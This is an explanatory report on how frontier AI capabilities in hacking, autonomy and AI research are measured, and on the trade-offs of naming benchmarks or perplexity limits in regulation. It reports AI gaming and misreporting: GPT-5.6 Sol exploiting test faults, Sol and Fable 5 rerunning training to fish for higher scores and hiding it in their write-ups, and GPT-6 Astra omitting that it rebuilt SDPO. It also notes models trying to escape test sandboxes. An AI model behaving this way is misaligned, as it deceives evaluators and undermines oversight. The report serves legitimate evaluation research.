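A model's performance on a range also understates what it could do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy cannot replace an uplift trial.

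The hardest range also does not necessarily represent the most common danger. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. Attackers were using cheap, capable open models, among other tools, to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, and none of the attacks exploited new kinds of weakness. The Last Ones, with its weak defences and planted route, probably resembles those attacks more than Zero Energy does. It still measures an ability that attackers use, although it can no longer rank the leading models.

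### Why evaluators measure cost and effort

Success rates can't distinguish between models that always succeed. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded on every attempt, but the newer model took about a third of the time and cost about 60% less. Slater argued in Axios that the next benchmarks should cover longer and more sophisticated attacks and measure how much effort or cost they require.

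Cost also affects who could carry out an attack, and how often. Almost any criminal could afford an attack that costs $168 in computing, and could try it on many companies. An attack that costs $1 million would be practical only for a government or a large criminal group with a valuable target.

If attempts are independent and each costs about the same, the expected cost of one success is

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success.

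Suppose one model costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $300 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. The expected cost per success is $500 for the first and about $333 for the second, so the second is cheaper to use despite its higher price per attempt. A test that reported only success rates or only prices would not show this.

The token budget also affects the success rate. In April, AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Reporting how performance changes with the budget gives regulators a better idea of what a patient or well-funded attacker could achieve.

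The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but the median cost of $168 is a better guide. A useful comparison would time human experts on the same attack. Some coverage instead compared the five-hour run with the five months that AISI spent building the range, which is a different job from attacking it.

The price of a model is also a commercial decision. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same attack would cost $84, but the model would be no more capable. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also reporting the time and tokens used.

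Irregular, a testing company that works closely with governments and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new benchmark in late June 2026. According to Axios, it tests whether models can carry out parts of a real attack, such as gaining higher privileges on a system or reaching a restricted network. Older benchmarks mostly used staged puzzles or patched flaws.

The new benchmark is probably FrontierCyber, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes. It uses real systems and groups its 226 challenges by predicted difficulty, so a regulator can see how hard a task a model can manage as well as how many tasks it solved. That would help in setting a threshold such as the one in Executive Order 14409.

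More realistic tests are harder to run safely. Slater told Axios that models increasingly try to break out of the isolated environments where his company tests them. AISI disabled internet access throughout the Zero Energy runs. Isolation protects outside systems, but it also removes tools and information that a real attacker would have.

FrontierCyber still clearly separated leading models in September. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The difference is 23 percentage points, with a standard error of about four.

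OpenAI released those two models about two months apart. If later models solved 52 more challenges every two months, they would finish the remaining 140 in less than six months. Progress may slow, however, because the unsolved challenges are probably the hardest.

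## What happened to the tests of autonomy and AI research?

Evaluators test how well models work on their own for two reasons. A model that can finish a long project without help could do more harm if someone misused it, or if it pursued a goal that nobody had given it. A model that can do AI research could help build its successors, which might then improve faster than anyone could check them. Owen and Bye point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that leading AI companies say they are building automated researchers, and that many people, including some at those companies, say the result could be extremely dangerous.

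The tests consist mostly of ordinary engineering and research problems. In METR's RE-Bench, models work on seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that software scores the results and that the time limits allow a comparison with human experts. METR later added RE-Bench tasks to a larger collection that it uses to measure a model's "time horizon".

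### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

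METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is

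p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵏ,

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

For example, if h is four hours and k is 1, the model has a 33% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. A regulator worried about what a model can do reliably would want the 80% horizon, while one worried about an attacker with many attempts would want the 50% horizon or an even longer one.

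METR warns against reading too much into either number. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier work. The people who attempt the tasks have no previous experience of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours.

### Too few long tasks

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't to bracket the model's ability. By February 2026 the leading models were solving some of the hardest tasks, and METR wrote that month that even its expanded collection was nearly saturated.

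METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier data suggested, this more than twelvefold range covers over 14 months of progress. Regulators could not have used the estimate to determine whether a rule for models with horizons above 40 hours, a working week, covered Opus 4.6.

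The next record was even harder to interpret. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder, METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

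Five tasks are too few even if a model attempts each one six times, because attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5, for example, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third. Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on five 16-hour tasks. If each task counts as one observation, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. Success rates one standard error below and above 50%, or 28% and 72%, correspond to horizons of about 6 and 41 hours in the formula above with k equal to 1. The shorter tasks narrow that range only if the curve that fits them also holds for longer ones.

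With so little data, the estimate also depends more on METR's method of analysis. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR's figures for how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those figures as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

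The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change how fast horizons grow. METR's measure is therefore much better evidence of the speed of progress than of whether a particular model exceeds a particular level, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

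Cheating added another source of error in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model often raised its score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and reported that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs.

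METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

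At that rate, a collection with tasks of up to eight working weeks would last about 11 months. Building it would be slow, because someone has to find out how long each task takes people. Three experts working full time on one eight-week task would work a total of 960 hours, and the leading models' horizon would grow by about 40% before they finished. METR can estimate the times instead, but Cotra cites such estimates as one reason recent results are noisy.

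METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks can still show what models cannot do. But METR's staff had to judge each evaluation themselves, so this kind of test takes more work to repeat than one that software can grade.

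### Anthropic's automated tests and its staff survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to publish a case that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

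Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of this ability, so they "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the next level. Anthropic expected to stop using them. The table compares some of the results with the company's thresholds.

| Automated test | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small, heavily used program (a kernel) | 427 times faster | 300 times, equal to 40 hours of expert work |
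| Speeding up language-model training | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, two versions | Best scores of 20.96 and 21.99 | 12, equal to 4 hours of human work |
| Writing a compiler, complex checks | 65.8% | 90%, equal to 40 hours of expert work |
| Hard software problems | 21.24 of 45 | Half |

The model was still below the mark on the last two tests, one of them by a wide margin. But the kernel result shows that a margin might mean little, because the same model can be on either side of the mark depending on the software around it. Opus 4.6 reached 427 with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result on the standard setup. The standard result was therefore below 214, well short of the mark of 300.

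Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding. In their first answers, though, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic contacted the five who had disagreed with the majority. It said that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and that others became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic had reason to check, because several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent with each other. But if it followed up only the answers that pointed to danger, the number of such answers could only fall. Some of the other 11 might also have changed their minds if Anthropic had asked them to reconsider.

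Even if the result of 0 out of 16 is accurate, up to about 17% of all research staff could hold the opposite view, at 95% confidence and assuming the 16 were a random sample. The survey question was also only whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 people had put the probability at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, but a 40% chance is far too high to rule out replacement.

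Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had criticised this kind of evidence when Anthropic used it in the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's automated autonomy tests were already mostly saturated then, and its decision depended on a staff survey. Anthropic considered it enough that most respondents thought the model could not do a junior researcher's job and most estimated that it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt argued that it would be strong evidence of danger if even a quarter of staff said the model *could* do the job. Five of the 16 staff surveyed about Opus 4.6, more than a quarter, initially said that it could.

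Greenblatt did agree that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold. He relied on other evidence, such as METR's time horizons, and on the assumption that the model was not a great leap from earlier ones. A reader replied that Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) than earlier models, which would weaken that assumption.

Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to build research tasks that take a person a week or two, publish the exact survey questions, and make sure staff had used the model for more than a week or two before answering. He also thought it would be fairly reasonable for a company to admit that good evaluation was too hard and that it was making its best guess, as long as it stopped presenting the result as an assurance.

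Anthropic came close to such an admission in its account of Opus 4.6. It said the case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that near-future models could cross it. Peter Barnett, whose work on the limits of evaluations appears earlier, responded that keeping to the original policy would probably have required Anthropic to pause development temporarily. His objection holds if the burden of proof is on the developer.

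### Research problems that models have not solved

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the first results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning method as good as one people invented recently. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Its inventors published it in January 2026, too late for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have learned about it in training.

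Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method. If B is the score of the existing method, S the score of SDPO and A the score of the model's own method, the share of the human gain that the model achieved is

(A − B) / (S − B).

Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous count. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method was no better than the existing one.

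Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A grader that read only the final scores would have overstated what the models had achieved. Epoch's staff discovered this only by reading the models' working, a step that makes the evaluation more trustworthy but slower.

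The test also became outdated before Epoch finished writing it up. Developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

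This is contamination, but precautions such as canary strings or hidden questions would not have prevented it, because the answer to the test was a scientific paper published for people to read. A test of whether a model can rediscover a real invention works only for models trained before the invention became public. The SDPO test lasted for one generation of models, because a high score no longer shows that a model can invent anything.

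The task can still test whether a model can carry out an idea it already knows. None of the newer models fully matched SDPO, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. To test invention again, Epoch will need another recent method, and the scores may not be comparable because some inventions are easier to find. A regulator who wanted an annual test would need a new invention every year and have to run the test before the next models learned about that invention.

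Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by testing an AI agent on two papers that were not yet public, so it could not look up the findings. They gave the agent the central question of each paper, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' original authors to review what it produced. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web.

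The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agent tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, it added caveats instead of changing it. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

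A rejection alone would be weak evidence, because conference reviews are partly a matter of luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. But these scores were near the bottom of the scale, and both reviewers were confident in them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same faults, so the first agent's software was probably not the main cause.

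The study's two larger weaknesses are that it covers only two papers and that the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew an AI had written the work. Both come from the features that make the test hard to exhaust, since only the original authors know an unpublished question well enough to judge the answer quickly. Each question can also be used only until its paper comes out, and one of the two papers is already public.

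### What developers and evaluators use instead

Staff surveys can also measure productivity. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff estimated that the model increased their output by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling). The range is so wide that the result depends heavily on who answers, and people may misjudge how long their work would have taken without the model.

An experiment avoids relying on their judgement. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike the uplift trials defined earlier, the experiment had no group without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models, not the total help either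 gives. Leaving out that group makes the experiment easy to repeat with each new generation, but it was a pilot with a single task, and models may help much less with choosing what to research.

Anthropic has since dropped the comparison with a junior researcher and adopted a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets the threshold at the point where Anthropic observes AI capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

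METR spent months inside Anthropic studying this question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress is roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the interval extends well above and below it. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

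Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

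A threshold based on the pace of progress concerns the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. But the pace becomes visible only after researchers have used a model for some time, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release that model. Such a threshold also still requires good benchmarks, because one of the measures used to estimate the pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results.

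Evaluators still have to combine several kinds of evidence when making a decision about a single model. In September 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR judged that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check. It based this mainly on one task, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, together with a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

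Other evaluators look at real work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, including the two with the highest scores on its index, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. Such ratings can show which parts of the work still need people, but they are the raters' opinions.

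Companies' own records can cover far more work than any of these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these horizons on the companies' models, but the gap fits its warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

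## What are the gains and risks of naming a test or a score in a rule?

### The case for naming

If a rule names a test, a developer knows before training starts what it will have to show. If the limit is 60% on that test, the company can run it during development, see how close the model is to the limit, and plan for safeguards or a delay. Under a process rule, the company has to guess what testing the regulator will accept. Guessing is harder for a small company with few lawyers and no history with the regulator.

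When companies all run the same test, a regulator can also compare their results, which it can't do with in-house tests such as Anthropic's long-form virology tasks. A breach is easier to prove too, because the regulator needs only the score and the limit. If a rule instead requires "state of the art" testing, each side can bring experts to argue about what that means.

A company also cannot swap the named test for an easier one or change what counts as a pass. Two of Anthropic's decisions give some reason to want this protection. In 2026, it changed its definition of the CB-2 biological threshold, which Mowshowitz thought made the threshold harder to reach. In its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, it went back to the five staff whose answers suggested danger. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but a fixed outside test would have prevented them.

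These gains depend on how much the rule specifies. Suppose a rule sets a limit of 60% on a 200-question test. A model with a 62% chance of answering each question correctly will meet that limit in about 30% of runs. A developer that could run the test five times and submit the lowest score would meet it about 84% of the time. The rule therefore has to specify how many runs count. It also has to fix the tools, the time allowed and the software around the model, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied by as much as 80 points depending on the setup.

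Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that US rules should centre on tests of weapons-related abilities instead of compute figures. They think compute thresholds are politically weak because no rule defines the harm it is meant to prevent. In January 2025, the Commerce Department extended its chip export controls into a wider regime that also covered trained models. Within four months it announced it would rescind this regime, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, the administration allowed exports of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could make these decisions without showing that the danger had changed, because nobody had specified what the danger was.

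Gupta and Reddie propose benchmarks that would each specify their data, measure of success, test conditions and hardware. A centre within the federal standards agency would design the benchmarks, and independent evaluators would run them continuously on secure government computers. If a dangerous application became possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately. Gupta and Reddie therefore want the government to choose the tests but not to freeze a score. They criticise WMDP, the set of hazardous-knowledge questions, for measuring a model's knowledge rather than what it can do.

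Gupta and Reddie's strongest argument is that small, specialised systems can be dangerous. Ukraine's military, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. A good benchmark might catch such systems, which a compute threshold misses. But there are far more small models than large ones, and a regulator learns nothing from a benchmark until someone has run it on the model in question. Gupta and Reddie admit that central testing could become a bottleneck. With a compute figure, the regulator can at least decide easily which models to look at first.

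### One limit in three kinds of rule

The damage from an outdated limit depends on what the law uses it for. In a hypothetical example, a legislature adopts a test of biological know-how and sets a limit of 60%, because experts believe a model scoring above that could help a novice. Developers release 20 models a year, four of which are dangerous. One of the four scores only 50% on the test but is dangerous because it can act as an agent, using tools and working through a long project.

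| | Year of adoption | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models above 60% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Harmless models above 60% | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| All models above 60% | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

If the score decides which models the law covers, the law at first covers four models, three of them dangerous. Two years later it covers 18. This error is tolerable if the duties are light, since it mostly means extra paperwork for harmless models. It is more serious if a small agency is supposed to use coverage to choose which models to study. An agency that can study four models a year in depth could study every covered model at first. Two years later, if it had no other way to choose, it would have a 22% chance of studying any particular one.

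If the same limit were a condition for release, it would keep 15 harmless models off the market to stop three dangerous ones. Companies would argue, correctly, that the score no longer distinguished their models from dangerous ones, and most governments would probably grant waivers or stop enforcing the rule before long. The three dangerous models would then benefit from the same leniency. A softer rule could allow release above 60% if the developer added safeguards. That would do less harm once the test became obsolete, because developers of harmless models would lose some money and convenience but could still sell their products.

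Raising the limit to 90% would let most models through again, including any that scored 65% and could already help a novice when the law passed. A higher limit makes sense only if experts have found that the old one was too cautious.

A law that only requires developers to run the test and report the score blocks no models and costs little. The reports are useful at first. Two years later, the regulator might receive 18 reports of high scores and be unable to tell which three models are dangerous. An experienced assessor would discount these reports, but a minister, a customer or a court might take a completed test as evidence that someone had checked the model for danger, even though the test could no longer detect it.

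The model that scores 50% falls outside the coverage rule, meets the release condition, and yields a reassuring report. Its developer would also have a good defence after an accident, because it had obeyed the law. A named test can therefore make a company less careful about dangers the test leaves out, unless the law also keeps a general duty to look for them.

MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, shows how quickly a score limit can become obsolete. Understanding AI records that GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when researchers published the test in 2020. A 60% limit would have looked generous then, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. If legislators had then raised the limit to 88%, GPT-4o would have exceeded it a year later with 88.7%. They could not have kept raising it, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, so a 95% limit would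 never have applied to an honest result.

A percentage is also a poor unit for a legal limit because equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in ability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks mostly show which of two models is better, not how much better. A move from 55% to 65% might reflect a minor improvement or the step that makes a model useful to an attacker. Legislators can sensibly set the limit at 60% only if someone has measured what people can do with models that score around that level, for example in an uplift trial.

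### Pressure on the score, and slow amendment

A score that decides whether a company can sell its product becomes a target. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but under a limit on dangerous capability they want low ones. If the limit is 60%, a model that scores 64% on a 200-question test has to get only eight more questions wrong to meet it. A developer might achieve this by making the model safer, or by reducing only the abilities the test covers and leaving the wider capability untouched, since either change would meet the limit.

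Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve this. Esposito and Zhang's definition of a question's "exposure" covers both leaked answers and any optimisation for the test's format or scoring rule. A company that knows roughly what a test looks like can tune a model for it without seeing any of the questions. This gives the regulator a score with a systematic error that a longer test would not reduce.

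Naming a test also gives power to whoever owns it. Esposito and Zhang argue that those who control benchmarks influence how the public understands AI progress. If a law named a private company's test, that company would also influence which products were legal, and developers would have a reason to seek its favour. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private test-makers invest too little in keeping tests valid, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A legal monopoly would not correct this by itself, since customers would have to use the test even after it was no longer valid.

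A test named in a law can lose much of its useful life before the law takes effect. Leading models passed the human or company standard on each of the older biological tests within about 15 months. If a legislature had chosen one of those tests the day it appeared and the law had taken effect a year later, the test would have remained useful for at most about three more months. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it, so any test named in the text would have been more than a year old by the time it applied.

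Executive agencies can move faster, as the Commerce Department did when it dropped its export regime. But officials who can quickly tighten a rule can also quickly loosen it under pressure from industry. Gupta and Reddie would address this by requiring officials to base each change on new test results. That would help only if the tests still gave clear results and the people running them were independent of both the companies and the officials who wanted the change.

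### What the popular benchmarks leave out

A legislator looking for a test to name might start with the ones that companies already report. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well such benchmarks match the concerns of the EU's code of practice. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers and chose five widely used benchmarks, including MMLU. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it matched the code better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

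The code lists 13 capabilities, such as autonomy, and nine "propensities", or tendencies, such as bias. Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which of these each question tested. They checked its judgements against experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

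| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up ("hallucinate") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the larger numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues assigned 844 questions to the risk of losing control of AI, but 813 of them concern human intentions or values. Those mostly test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model could answer them all correctly and still ignore its instructions.

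The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out programming benchmarks and a specialist biosecurity test that appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Public tests of hacking (Cybench) and AI research (RE-Bench) already existed. The check on the language model also provides little evidence about rare categories. If 100 of the 194,955 questions had concerned evading oversight, a random sample of 597 would have contained 0.3 of them on average, so the experts would probably not have seen any. The zeros are still believable, because exam questions about general knowledge, common sense and social bias are unlikely to test self-replication.

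The study is therefore a good argument against naming a popular general benchmark in a safety rule, but a weaker one against naming a specialist test. A law that named Cybench in 2024 would at least have required a test of hacking ability, although leading models would have solved nearly all of it by early 2026. Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to ask for several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming and monitoring, and not to rely too heavily on standard benchmarks.

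### Perplexity as a common limit

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue publicly about perplexity, a measure that has no questions to leak and no top score for models to reach. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its average loss is

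L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is eᴸ, so L is also known as log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower values are better. Developers usually measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

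*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

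On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This would be an agreement between companies, not a law, but it raises the same questions as a rule that names a test.

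Perplexity has two advantages over a question set. It keeps falling as models improve, so it can still distinguish between models that all score at the top of the usual tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can also calculate it before reinforcement learning and long before release, so it suits a rule about what to build next.

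But models could reach a limit on perplexity quickly. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 at the older rate, but only about seven weeks at the newer one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

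Raw losses per token are also not comparable between companies. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 175, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 350. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second model appears far more advanced. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this example, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text, one that none of the models had seen in training.

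Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. OpenAI's own data support the objection. Mowshowitz notes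 that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point in a comment on Manheim's post. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought perplexity harder to game than most other plausible measures. Both views can be right, because a measure may be reliable for research when developers have had little reason to distort it, then become unreliable once their permission to continue depends on it.

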